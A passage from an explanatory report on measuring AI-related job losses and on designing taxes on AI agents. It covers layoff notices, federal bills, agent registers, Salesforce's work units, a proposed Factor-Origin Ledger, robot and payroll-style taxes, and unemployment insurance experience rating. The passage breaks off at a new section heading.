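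Firm-level studies that do observe AI use also disagree. Raymond and Dillon found that GitHub Copilot reduced the hiring of junior engineers, which fits the Stanford result. But entry-level jobs grew at the firms that spent the most on AI, which does not fit unless their growth reduced entry-level jobs at other firms that the payroll data also cover.

Even if the Stanford estimate is exactly right, a tax office could not apply it to a single firm. Suppose a firm employed 50 young programmers last year and employs 42 now, a fall of 16%. If people join and leave at random, a count of 50 will commonly rise or fall by about seven (the square root of 50) even if the firm's plans don't change. The researchers could detect an effect because they averaged over a very large number of employers. A tax based on that average would charge every firm with exposed occupations, including firms that had never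 bought an AI product.

### What employers say about their own layoffs

Employers know more than statisticians about why they cut jobs, so another approach is to ask them. American employers above a certain size must give advance notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 New York became the first state to ask on its notice form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the job losses. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. Bloomberg reported that by early 2026 about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since the change, and none had answered yes.

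Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the reasons that companies give when they announce cuts. According to its figures, as reposted by longform.social (2026), companies attributed 54,836 American job cuts to AI in 2025, about 5% of the total. The figure for February 2026 was 4,680, roughly 10% of that month's cuts.

The two counts measure different things. New York's covers one state and only layoffs large enough to require notice, and Challenger's relies on whatever reason a company chooses to announce. Still, if the 5% applied to New York's filers, about eight of the 160 companies should have said yes. (That assumes AI cuts come in layoffs of ordinary size. If a few very large layoffs account for most of them, the expected number is lower.)

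Part of the gap probably exists because crediting AI with job cuts can impress investors. Switzer reported that WiseTech, an Australian software company, presented about 2,000 job cuts in February 2026 as a "deep AI transformation". AI Agent Store's *This Weekly Update* (2026) summarizes a Harvard Business Review investigation that found companies laying people off because they expect AI to be important, not because it already does the jobs.

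On a labor department form, by contrast, a company gains nothing by attributing layoffs to automation and risks bad publicity. It can usually defend answering no, because most layoffs have several causes and nobody else has the information to rank them.

An employer can be wrong about why it is cutting jobs without intending to mislead anyone. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-center jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The union replied that call volumes were rising, and the following month the bank reversed the decision and apologized. A tax charged on the announcement would have had to be refunded. Without a union to dispute the bank's explanation, a tax office might have accepted it.

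Even if employers' statements aren't honest, officials could compare what a company tells its shareholders with what it files with the government and ask it to explain any difference. Companies would probably respond by disclosing less to both.

### How the federal bills define an AI job loss

Several bills in Congress would collect better data, and they differ most in how they link a job loss to AI.

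| Bill | Who provides the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Large companies and federal agencies, every quarter | The layoff is substantially due to AI replacing or automating the work |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Federal agencies, which would have to track layoffs better | AI is "a substantial factor" in the layoff |
| S. 4476, Workforce Transparency Act | AI providers and their business customers, if they choose | None |

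Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require companies to report layoffs, the people they hired because of AI, those they retrained, and the positions they left unfilled. A House bill that Representative Jacobs co-introduced would also make large employers and federal agencies disclose AI-related layoffs. The wording of the PREPARE Act's test in the table is from Osmonbekov (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* lists two Republican and two Democratic senators as the act's sponsors.

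The tests are worded similarly but could give very different numbers. Imagine that a firm with 100 clerks loses a client that accounted for 60% of their work, gives an AI agent the remaining 40%, and lays off all 100. A layoff can have more than one substantial factor, so all 100 might count under the PREPARE Act's wording. Under the Clarity Act, the firm could argue that it cut the jobs mainly because it lost the client, and report 40 or even none. If the firm had laid off the clerks before the agent could do the work, hoping that it soon would, it could say that AI had not yet replaced anything.

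The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4476, avoids the problem by not asking about job losses. The bill, which Warner introduced in April with Senator Ted Budd, would let AI providers and business customers volunteer statistics on how people use AI, sorted by broad categories such as writing or coding, by place, by age range and over time. The Labor Department would publish the statistics without identifying participants. In effect, the bill would extend something like the Anthropic Economic Index to any company willing to take part, and like the index, it would not show what happens to jobs.

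The bill has other gaps that would matter for a tax based on it. It leaves out AI systems that a company designs mainly for its own internal use. It counts a business as an "enterprise customer" only if it has a negotiated contract, so a small firm on a standard subscription could not report. Participants may not submit data about a particular employer's performance, and federal agencies could not penalize a company for refusing to take part. These limits are reasonable for a research program that depends on voluntary participation, but they rule out using the data to assess an individual firm.

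One provision of the bill would set up a working group to publish or improve labor statistics that combine age with occupation, a combination the Stanford study depends on. Researchers could then rely less on a private payroll company's records.

### People the firm never hired

Reduced hiring may be the most common way that AI replaces workers, and it is the hardest to record. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs, but they did describe reduced hiring and jobs reorganized around AI. Almost none of this would appear in mass-layoff notices.

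Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, and that its AI agents work far more hours than its employees. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and less on technical expertise. A smaller junior share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires. If a company hired 30 juniors among 100 recruits one year and 50 among 250 the next, the junior share would fall from 30% to 20% even though the company hired 20 more juniors. To tell whether AI had reduced junior hiring, we would need to know how many juniors the company would have hired without it.

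The Clarity Act's question about unfilled positions comes closest to capturing this, but it works best when someone leaves and the firm decides not to replace them. Suppose a firm's ten clerks process 1,000 invoices a day. The firm buys an agent, doubles its business and processes 2,000 invoices a day with the same ten clerks. It has no layoffs or vacancies to report, and its payroll is unchanged. A tax office could claim that the agent replaced ten clerks the firm would otherwise have hired, but only by assuming that the firm would have grown as much without the agent. The firm could reply that it would not have won the extra business without it.

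## How firms count AI agents and value their work

When a firm grows without hiring, the growth doesn't appear in its payroll records, but the firm does keep records of its AI agents. If those records showed how many agents it runs and what their work is worth, governments could base a tax on the agents instead of on the employees the firm didn't hire.

### What a firm records about an agent

Firms keep these records mainly for security and cost control. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the accounting system and the bank, and someone at the firm must be able to find it and switch it off. Software companies now sell registers for this purpose. In May 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent an identity in the same directory as a company's employee accounts. AI vendors also let business customers divide an account among teams and set a monthly budget for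 each team.

The register entry for an accounts agent might look like this. (The entries are illustrative.)

| Record | Entry | What a tax office could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | invoice-agent-07 | That the agent exists |
| Human owner | Head of accounts payable | Whom to question (the firm would owe the tax) |
| Permissions | Reads invoices and orders, schedules payments up to $5,000 | What the agent could do alone |
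| Log | Every step, with times and approvals | What it did alone |
| Token budget | $2,000 a month for the accounts team | A ceiling on cost, usually for several agents together |
| Completed tasks | 4,300 invoices matched last month | How much work it did |

A tax office would learn more from the permissions and the log than it could on the day of purchase. But a log of approvals records only clicks, so it doesn't show whether the person read the invoice.

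The table has no entry for the clerk who used to match the invoices. A tax office could require one, but the firm would fill it in itself, and a growing firm that had replaced no one could truthfully leave it blank.

Firms also have no reason to falsify these registers now, because an entry costs nothing. If each entry were taxed, teams would leave agents off the register or describe them as ordinary scripts. The tax office would collect less revenue, and the firm's security staff would lose track of software that can move money.

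### Two published counts

The best-known headcount comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. Its global managing partner, Bob Sternfels, put its workforce at 60,000, with 40,000 people and 20,000 agents. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that he said at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026 that the number of agents was closer to 25,000, and that a company representative confirmed the higher figure. Eighteen months earlier, McKinsey had only a few thousand agents.

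No law or accounting standard defines what one agent is, so it is hard to know what McKinsey's 25,000 agents are. If a consultant builds an assistant that formats slides and 300 colleagues use copies of it, McKinsey could count one agent or 300. SightsIn Plus' *McKinsey Workforce* (2026) reports that the firm increased its client-facing staff by 25% while reducing its other staff. Some of the agents may therefore help consultants while others do work that support staff used to do, but a single headcount includes both.

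Salesforce, an American company that sells customer-management software, counts the tasks that AI agents complete instead of the number of agents. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* (2026) defines the unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent". A task can be processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or using a tool. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) gives a differently worded definition that includes making a decision.

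If a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent reads the question, works out what information it needs, looks up the order and sends a reply. Under the published definition, this could count as one to four units.

The company's own totals show how much depends on the method.

| Quarter ending | Agentic work units |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 771 million |
| April 2026 | 1.6 billion |
| July 2026 | 3.2 billion, later restated as 4 billion |
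| October 2026 | 7.2 billion |

The April figure comes from Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, and the original July figure comes from the company's results (Salesforce, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, and EconoTimes (2026), in *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, both report the restatement, but neither explains what changed in the method. Under a tax of a tenth of a cent per unit, the restatement would have added $800,000 to the tax bill for a quarter that had already ended.

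Salesforce's earlier totals don't add up either. It reported 2.4 billion units to date at the end of January and 1.6 billion more in the next quarter, but gave the new total as 3.8 billion instead of 4 billion. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so the company had probably revised the count before.

The units also cover very different kinds of work. They include searches and file summaries that employees request and use in Slack, the company's workplace messaging app. Agents that serve customers, which are more likely to take over a person's job, produced 232 million units in the quarter to April, about one in seven. The amount of computing per unit also varies. Salesforce (2026) reported 19 trillion tokens and the 2.4 billion units, or roughly 7,900 tokens per unit if both totals cover the same activity. The company expects simple tasks to need fewer tokens over time and complex ones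 possibly more.

Salesforce publishes these numbers to show investors that customers use its products, so it benefits from a broad definition of the unit, though having to pay tax on each unit would reverse that incentive.

### One agent or fifty

A better definition would not solve another problem with headcounts, which is that an agent can start other agents. Suppose a firm has 500 invoices to match and each takes six seconds. One agent can match them all in 50 minutes, or it can start fifty copies of itself, give each ten invoices, and finish in one minute.

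| Way of counting | One agent for 50 minutes | One agent that starts fifty for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that ran that day | 1 | 51 |
| Most agents running at once | 1 | 51 |
| Entries in the register | 1 | 1 if the firm registers the program, 51 if it registers each copy |
| Agent-minutes spent on invoices | 50 | 50 |

With a tax of $1,000 per agent, the firm would owe $1,000 for the first method and as much as $51,000 for the second. The invoices, the result and the effect on the accounts clerk are the same for both. The second method probably uses slightly more tokens, because every copy has to read the instructions.

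Firms could also merge agents. A company with separate agents for invoices, expenses and payroll could replace them with one program that has three sets of instructions. If every firm did this, a small bakery and a multinational bank would pay the same flat tax.

Headcounts work for employees because a firm cannot split one person into fifty or merge three people into one. For part-time staff, firms add up hours and convert them into full-time equivalents. Firms could count agent-hours in the same way, and Anthropic has compared the hours its agents work with those of its employees, but an agent on faster chips does the same work in fewer hours. An imputed wage, a notional salary that the law assigns to a machine, still requires someone to decide how many salaries to assign. Tokens are harder to split or merge than agents, but they have their own measurement problems.

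### Where the cost appears in the accounts

A tax office could look at what a firm spends on agents instead of counting them. American firms record that spending differently in their financial accounts depending on how they obtained the agent.

| How the firm gets the agent | Where the cost appears |
|---|---|
| It subscribes | Operating expense, usually under the department that uses the agent |
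| It pays an AI vendor or cloud provider by use | Operating expense, which rises and falls with use |
| Its own programmers build the agent | Much of their pay becomes an asset, internal-use software, whose cost the firm spreads over several years as amortization |
| A vendor adds the agent to software the firm already buys | No separate entry |

The third row is the strangest for a tax that compares labor with software, because the programmers' wages become a software cost. The fourth is becoming more common. Faisal reports that Salesforce increasingly bundles agents into the licenses its customers already buy, and that its results in December 2026 gave no separate revenue figure for Agentforce, its agent platform, after publishing one for four quarters. Salesforce (2026) had already announced in May that it would report ordinary applications and the agents inside them in the same revenue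 category. If the seller doesn't separate the two, the buyer can't use the invoice to separate them.

Software firms are also moving from subscriptions to charges based on how much customers use AI and whether it helps their business, according to The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI*. An agent could therefore move from the first row of the table to the second even if its work stays the same.

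In November 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting rules for American companies, issued a standard (ASU 2024-03) that will make public companies' labor costs easier to see. These companies currently report expenses in broad lines such as "selling, general and administrative". Under the standard they must state in a note how much of each such line consists of employee compensation, inventory purchases, depreciation and amortization of intangible assets. The standard applies to fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026, so most companies will first publish the breakdown in their annual reports in early 2028.

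This list has no separate category for software. Companies put subscriptions and cloud bills in a remainder with items such as legal fees and insurance, which they must describe in words but need not quantify. Amortization includes software that a firm owns, but it may also include patents and customer lists acquired with other businesses. Labor spending and software spending will therefore not be comparable.

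If a public company replaced the $60,000 clerk with the $25,000 subscription, its note would show employee compensation down by at least $60,000 and the remainder up by $25,000. Hiring an outside bookkeeping firm would produce the same pattern. The figures also combine a company's operations in all countries and omit the number of employees and their occupations. A tax office could not calculate a bill from them, though they could help investors ask good questions.

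### The Factor-Origin Ledger

Accounts record what an agent costs but not what it contributes, so some researchers want a new kind of account. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma et al., September 2026) has the most explicit design. The proposed system would measure how much of a firm's output comes from machines and tax that part at a rate that depends on what happened to the workers.

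The first component is an activity passport for every agent or robot above a certain size. It lists the machine's identifier, legal owner, place of operation, type of task, energy and computing use, output, safety class and the origin of its AI model. The machine has no legal rights or duties, and the company that benefits from it owes the tax. The paper does not give a number for the threshold, so the fifty short-lived copies might all fall below it.

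The second component, the Factor-Origin Ledger, divides the value that a firm adds in each "production episode" among five factors: human labor, AI, robots, data and conventional capital such as buildings. The shares must add up to 1. A classifier then labels the episode as substitution, augmentation, new task or replacement for safety reasons, based partly on a displacement score. This score is the estimated probability that human hours fell, given the machines involved and the characteristics of the firm and industry.

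The result depends heavily on what counts as an episode, which the paper leaves open. If an episode is one insurance claim, the agent that halves the human time per claim scores high, because human hours fall in every episode. It does so even where cheaper claims bring in so many customers that total human hours double. If an episode is a year of business, the same agent scores low where total hours double and high where demand hardly grows.

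The tax is a rate multiplied by a base. The base is the value that the ledger attributes to AI and robots, minus the cost of running them. The rate is

r = max(0, r₀ + αS + βC + γE + δX + ηR − θA − λT − μB − νN)

where r₀ is a starting rate, the Greek letters are weights, and the other letters measure the following.

| Raises the rate | Lowers the rate |
|---|---|
| S: how far the firm has replaced its workers | A: gains in productivity and pay for staff who work with the machines |
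| C: market concentration | T: retraining |
| E: the burden of job losses on the local area | B: share ownership among employees |
| X: environmental costs of computing | N: new kinds of jobs for people |
| R: lost payroll tax revenue | |

This formula does not use the classifier's four types. In effect, the design replaces the line between substitution and augmentation with a sliding scale, so officials do not have to decide which side a firm falls on. But because the rate cannot drop below zero, a firm whose agents only help its staff can owe no tax but never receives a subsidy.

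Syed and colleagues illustrate the formula with an imaginary delivery company that replaces 100 dispatchers and drivers with 30 couriers, 40 AI agents and 50 delivery robots. The company adds $1 million of value in a month, of which the ledger attributes 25% to AI and 30% to robots. Together these shares come to $550,000, and subtracting $50,000 of running costs leaves a base of $500,000. The rate starts at 12%, rises by 5.6 points for the lost jobs, and falls by 3 points for retraining and 2 for fewer accidents. At the final rate of 12.6%, the company owes $63,000, of which 40% would pay for lower payroll taxes and 60% would go into a public investment fund.

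The company would owe $60,000 from the 12% starting rate even if it had cut no jobs. The surcharge for the 70 lost jobs adds $28,000 a month, or $400 per job, which would replace only about half of the $765 a month in payroll tax on the clerk earning $60,000. The tax depends more on the estimated shares than on the layoffs. If the ledger showed 15% of the value coming from AI instead of 25%, the tax would fall by $12,600, nearly as much as if the company had cut half as many jobs.

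The authors have illustrated this design with a simulated economy of 10,000 households but have not tested it on a real firm. They report that their system steadies public revenue and reduces poverty when wages shrink sharply, but they give no figures. They acknowledge that firms might label replacing workers as augmentation, split automated tasks into small pieces, or send false data to the tax office.

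### Dividing the value between a person and an agent

Everything in the ledger depends on the value shares, and Syed and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate them. A firm could remove the AI and measure how much output falls, or use statistical estimates from many firms. It could also use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. Each member receives the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the members could join.

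Suppose a person working alone produces 60 units, an agent alone produces 20, and the two together produce 100. If the person joins first, the person adds 60 and the agent adds the remaining 40. If the agent joins first, it adds 20 and the person adds 80. Averaging the two cases gives the person a share of 70 and the agent a share of 30.

Suppose the vendor improves the agent so that it could produce 60 alone, while the two together still produce 100. Each adds 60 when joining first and 40 when joining second, so each gets a share of 50. The last column of the table applies the delivery company's rate of 12.6% to the agent's share, ignoring costs.

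| | Agent alone | Together | Person's share | Agent's share | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 3.78 |
| Improved agent | 60 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 6.30 |
| Agent that cannot finish without a person | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2.52 |

Between the first row and the second, the tax rises by two-thirds although the firm produces the same output with the same employee. The increase comes from something that never happened, namely the agent working alone. A defender of the method could reply that the improved agent does make the person easier to replace. But the firm has not replaced anyone, and it pays 6.30 while it keeps the employee, compared with 7.56 if it dismisses the employee and lets the agent produce 60 alone. (A displacement surcharge would widen that gap.)

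The third row shows how a firm could cut its tax by 60%. If the improved agent needs a person to approve every result, it produces nothing alone, and its share falls from 50 to 20. Adding an "approve" button would be enough, so the ledger has the same weakness as a test based on autonomy.

To calculate the shares, the tax office also needs output figures for arrangements the firm doesn't use, such as the agent or the employee working alone. The agent's output is easier to measure, since the firm can run the agent alone on last month's invoices. The employee may have used the agent for years and forgotten how to work without it, and output figures from before the firm adopted the agent may be out of date. With five factors, there are 32 combinations to value, including the empty one, and some, such as delivery robots without a depot, make little sense.

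A firm's tax also depends on which factors are counted separately. The ledger treats all AI as one factor, so a firm can't change its tax by splitting one agent into fifty. But data is a separate factor, and the ledger does not tax its share. Suppose the original agent is useless without the firm's customer records, the records are useless without the agent, and the person doesn't need the records. The Shapley shares are then about 66.7 for the person, 16.7 for the agent and 16.7 for the data. Listing the records separately cuts the taxable share from 30 to 16.7, and most firms that use agents have some records they could list.

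## Taxes based on the worker replaced

The Factor-Origin Ledger requires an estimate of what an agent contributes, which nobody can observe directly. Other proposals base the tax on the worker who was replaced. When a firm dismisses a clerk earning $60,000, the tax office already knows that it collected $9,180 in payroll tax on the clerk's wages, and it could keep charging the firm that amount.

### Neutrality and revenue

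Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, make the legal case for a tax of this kind. In their example, a robot costs $50,000 over some period and an employee costs $45,000, but tax benefits bring the robot's cost down to $40,000, so the firm automates only because of the tax system. Abbott and Bogenschneider want the system to be at least neutral between people and machines, and they don't want automation to reduce tax revenue.

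"Should Robots Pay Taxes?" offers five options, three of which don't depend on identifying a replaced worker. The government could deny firms some deductions for machines. It could abolish employers' payroll contributions, although this would drain Social Security faster, or raise the corporate tax rate, which would also cost firms that had automated nothing. The other two options are a layoff tax modeled on unemployment insurance and a "corporate self-employment tax" on firms whose payroll is small compared with their profits.

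Neutrality and revenue require different amounts of tax. If the clerk and an equally good agent both cost $60,000 before tax, a charge of $4,590 on the agent, matching the employer's half of the payroll tax, would be neutral. Replacing all the lost payroll tax would take $9,180, and at that level the firm would have a reason to keep the clerk even if the agent were slightly better. (Economists would put the neutral charge somewhat higher, since clerks might accept lower pay if they didn't owe their own half of the tax.)

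### A notional salary for a machine

Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law in Geneva, proposed taxing a machine's imputed salary, set at what a person would earn for the same work. The firm that uses the machine would pay, at least until the law gave machines some tax status of their own. Switzerland has long taxed homeowners similarly, on the rent their homes would bring in. Officials can estimate that rent because other people rent similar homes, but they could estimate a machine's salary this way only if people still did the same job.

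Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a simpler version of the argument in 2017. If a person does $50,000 worth of work in a factory, the government taxes that income, and Gates thought it should tax a robot that does the same work at a similar level (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, objected that it was illogical to single out robots as destroyers of jobs, and gave the example of airport kiosks that print boarding passes (Summers, 2017, *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*).

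Gates returned to the idea in August 2026 in an essay calling for taxes on both robots and tokens. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes Gates's answer to critics that society can tolerate "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". Gates also wants to exempt purely beneficial uses of AI, such as making medicine and education cheaper. That would require another legal line, probably a harder one to draw, since cheaper medicine may come from employing fewer people in clinics.

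A month later, Gates gave a more exact formula in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. The government would define a unit of labor and charge the same FICA tax (the federal payroll tax) on it, whether a person or a robot did the work (The News International, *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs*, 2026). If the 2017 proposal covers income tax as well as payroll tax, this version would raise less, by about $5,000 a year for the clerk.

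Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who first led the Allen Institute for AI, agrees with Gates about the problem, but Etzioni (2026), in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, argues that two of Gates's three remedies would fail. He supports only the tax on robots that replace workers. Etzioni told Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, that taxing tokens is "like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter" because it measures effort, not displacement.

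Etzioni is right that tokens don't measure displacement. The number of robots doesn't measure it either, since one robot may replace three people and another none. A tax limited to robots that replace workers still requires a way to identify those workers.

### The rate problem

Agents may soon be much cheaper than the people whose work they do. Suppose an agent costs $6,000 a year and does all the work of a clerk who costs $60,000.

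| Charge on the firm | Amount | Share of the agent's price | Share of lost payroll tax replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% of the clerk's wage | $9,180 | 153% | 100% |
| 7.65% of the clerk's wage (the employer's half) | $4,590 | 76.5% | 50% |
| 15.3% of the agent's cost | $918 | 15.3% | 10% |

None of these charges would save the clerk's job, because even with the highest one the agent costs $15,180, less than a quarter of the $64,590 the firm pays for the clerk. If the price of the agent falls to $600, a charge based on the wage still raises $9,180, more than 15 times the price, while a charge based on the agent's cost raises $92.

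The wage-based charge therefore protects revenue better, but it can also stop firms from using agents for work that no one would otherwise do. For example, a small shop that has never had a bookkeeper might value a year of bookkeeping at $10,000, and an agent could do it for $6,000. With the $9,180 charge, the shop would have to pay $15,180, so it wouldn't buy the agent. The shop would miss out on a $4,000 gain, the government would collect nothing, and no bookkeeper would get a job. With a charge of $918, the shop would still buy the agent.

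A tax office could exempt the shop if it knew that the agent had not replaced anyone. It would then have to exempt every firm that said it would never have hired a person for the work, including the growing firm that doubled its invoices with the same ten clerks.

### Who is the comparison worker?

Gates's unit of labor might be an hour or an amount of output. Hours don't work well, because an agent may do in a minute what takes a clerk an hour, and a tax on one minute's wages would raise almost nothing. Taxing by output requires someone to decide how much a person produces.

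An official could reasonably compare an agent that matches 4,300 invoices a month with a clerk working on paper or with a clerk using ordinary accounting software. If a clerk working on paper can match 1,000, the agent does the work of 4.3 clerks, and a charge of 15.3% on their wages comes to about $39,500 a year. If a clerk with the software can match 4,300, the agent does the work of one clerk and the charge is $9,180.

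The comparison also depends on the wage assumed. A clerk in Manhattan earns more than one in rural Mississippi, and a contractor who does the same work in Manila owes no American payroll tax. If the firm would otherwise have sent its invoices abroad for processing, a person doing the work would have paid no such tax.

These choices get harder as automation spreads. If a tax office used accounting clerks' 2018 pay as the reference, the tax on software would be 39% higher in real terms than if it used their 1980 pay, even though the software does basic bookkeeping that the remaining clerks no longer do. The office could instead adjust the 1980 wage for inflation, but then the tax would depend on the occupation as it was decades ago. Once nobody does a job by hand, an old wage is the only one available.

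New firms raise the same difficulty. An accounting company that opens with three employees and forty agents has dismissed nobody and has no earlier payroll to compare with. An older rival that used to employ fifty clerks and now also runs on agents would owe tax under any rule based on the people it let go. The two firms would pay different amounts of tax for doing the same work in the same way.

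### Customers that other firms lose

Gates, Abbott and Bogenschneider all want to make up for lost revenue. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) give a different reason for taxing automation, which is that layoffs take customers away from other firms.

Their model has N identical firms that sell to a group of consumers that includes their own workers. A firm that automates a job saves s, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. The displaced worker then spends less, and the firms together lose sales of

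ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, and η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that laid off the worker loses only ℓ/N. Its rivals lose the rest. Every firm can foresee this, and each still does better by automating, whatever the others do.

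With the paper's illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the loss of a $60,000 clerk's job costs the firms a total of ℓ = $21,000 in sales. If there are N = 10 firms, the clerk's employer bears $2,100 of that loss but saves $54,000 by using a $6,000 agent. The tax that would make the employer take the whole loss into account is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or $18,900, about twice the payroll tax on the clerk.

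Firms would still automate some jobs under the tax. In the model, each additional job is harder to automate than the last. As long as this keeps firms from automating every job, the tax would reduce automation by about 36%. A tax on profits would not change the amount of automation, because it takes the same percentage however many jobs a firm automates. If the argument is right, taxing profits more heavily would not let governments avoid identifying automated work.

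Much of the tax rate depends on facts unrelated to the agent. A monopolist would owe nothing, because it already bears the whole loss, while one of two equal rivals would owe $10,500. The tax would be zero if displaced clerks found new jobs at the same pay, and it would become a subsidy if they found better-paid ones.

How much spending disappears is uncertain. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that if owners spend some, the problem shrinks but remains. However, the model has only one sector, and owners may spend their gains in another. The authors believe that adding sectors would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them. But spending from the extra profits would also reach all of them. The authors acknowledge that displacement has not yet happened on the scale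 needed to test the argument.

The model also leaves out the question of which jobs AI replaced, because it assumes that each automated task displaces exactly one worker, so the amount of automation always equals the number of layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would have tax authorities estimate automation from mandatory reports, payroll records and audits of what firms buy, and they argue that even an imprecise tax would help. But if AI agents made claims so cheap to process that an insurer's total human hours doubled, those records would still show heavy automation, and the insurer would owe the tax even though it had added jobs.

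### New York's displacement surcharge

A displacement surcharge applies only when an actual worker loses a job, so it doesn't depend on hypothetical workers. Two members of the New York State Assembly proposed one in *An Act to amend the tax law* (A8179, 2023). A corporation would owe the surcharge in any year when it displaced an employee because technology had replaced the employee's position. "Technology" includes machinery, AI algorithms and computer applications, and the list is not exhaustive, so a spreadsheet could count.

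The amount would equal all state and local taxes based on the employee's wages in the final year of employment, whether the employee or the company paid them. These include state income tax, unemployment insurance and local occupational taxes. For a single clerk earning $60,000, that is roughly $3,000, or about $5,000 if the clerk lives in New York City and also pays its income tax.

The company would pay the surcharge only once, and it would be less than a tenth of the $58,590 the company saves each year with the $6,000 agent. The calculation excludes federal payroll tax. The bill doesn't define "final year", which could mean the last twelve months or the calendar year in which the job ended. If it means the calendar year, a company could reduce the surcharge to almost nothing by dismissing people in January.

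The surcharge would apply to companies that pay New York's corporate franchise tax. Many law and accounting firms don't pay that tax because they are partnerships of individuals, so a law firm that replaced its junior lawyers with agents would probably owe nothing.

The bill's biggest gap is its test for replacement. It does not set a standard of proof, require a report, or specify how to treat a job that technology takes over in part. If an agent does 70% of the clerk's tasks and a colleague does the rest, the firm can argue that the colleague replaced the clerk.

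Another proposal, the New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S01854* (2025), would charge 2% of a corporation's business income. According to its summary, it would apply to certain corporations that use AI or data mining, or that have more than a threshold number of employees displaced by AI. An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act*, set the threshold at fifteen. Under that displacement test alone, a corporation with $10 million of business income would owe nothing after displacing fifteen people and $200,000 after displacing either sixteen or a thousand. If using AI is enough to trigger the tax, as the summary suggests, the number of people displaced would hardly matter.

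### What unemployment insurance does differently

The United States already has a tax that rises with layoffs. States fund unemployment benefits by taxing employers, and under a system called experience rating, an employer's tax rate depends on its layoff record. Most states keep an account for each employer, adding the taxes it pays and subtracting the benefits its former employees draw, and raise its rate when the balance falls.

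This works without any finding about technology, because the state only needs to know that someone lost a job through no fault of their own. It usually finds out from the worker, who has to file a claim to get paid. The employer can dispute the claim but can't hide the layoff.

The charge also depends on how long the worker draws benefits. A clerk who finds a job within a week adds little or nothing to the old employer's charges, while one who draws benefits for six months adds thousands of dollars. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's terms, the insurance system measures part of η after the fact, whereas a tax on the day of the layoff would have to rely on an estimate.

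Firms pay a higher unemployment insurance rate after layoffs, but only on the wages of the workers who remain. This flaw matters more with agents than it did before. Suppose a state taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's pay, and a firm with 100 clerks pays 2%, or $20,000 a year. If the firm lays off 50 clerks and its rate rises to 8%, it pays $40,000. If it lays off all 100, it has no wages left to tax and pays nothing. A layoff tax on automation would instead need to charge a fixed sum for each worker laid off.

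The table compares New York's surcharge with a fixed charge on every layoff, whatever its cause.

| What the firm does | Surcharge for replacement by technology | Charge on every layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lays people off and gives another reason | Owes nothing unless officials can disprove the reason | Owes it |
| Lays people off and hires a supplier that uses agents | Can argue that the supplier, not technology, replaced them | Owes it |
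| Lets people leave and doesn't replace them | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Grows without hiring | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

The insurance model prevents the first two ways of avoiding the tax because it applies regardless of why a layoff happened. This is a large advantage, since none of the roughly 160 companies that filed layoff notices in New York blamed automation. But Abbott and Bogenschneider's version would lose this advantage. They would collect layoff data from the states and charge the tax only to the extent that the Treasury attributed the layoffs to automation, so firms would again have a reason to blame something else.

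A tax that ignores the cause of layoffs would also fall on firms that lost a customer or had a bad year. It would sometimes fall on the wrong firm. If a new accounting company that runs on agents takes half of an older company's clients, the older company lays off clerks and owes the tax, while the new one owes nothing. A firm that expects to pay for every layoff may also hire fewer people and buy an agent instead.

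Attrition is slower than a layoff, but if a fifth of a firm's clerks leave each year and the firm stops replacing them, it goes from 100 clerks to 51 in three years. Neither kind of charge would have applied to the firms that hired fewer engineers after adopting GitHub Copilot. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would make employers report each year how AI affects their hiring as well as their layoffs, but it was still awaiting the governor's signature in July, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

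Firms could also avoid the tax by laying people off before it passes. Abbott and Bogenschneider expect this to happen while legislators are still debating the tax, and they say the law would have to measure employment from an earlier date. That would work for firms that already exist, though some would be taxed for decisions they made before the tax existed.

### Comparing a firm with its industry

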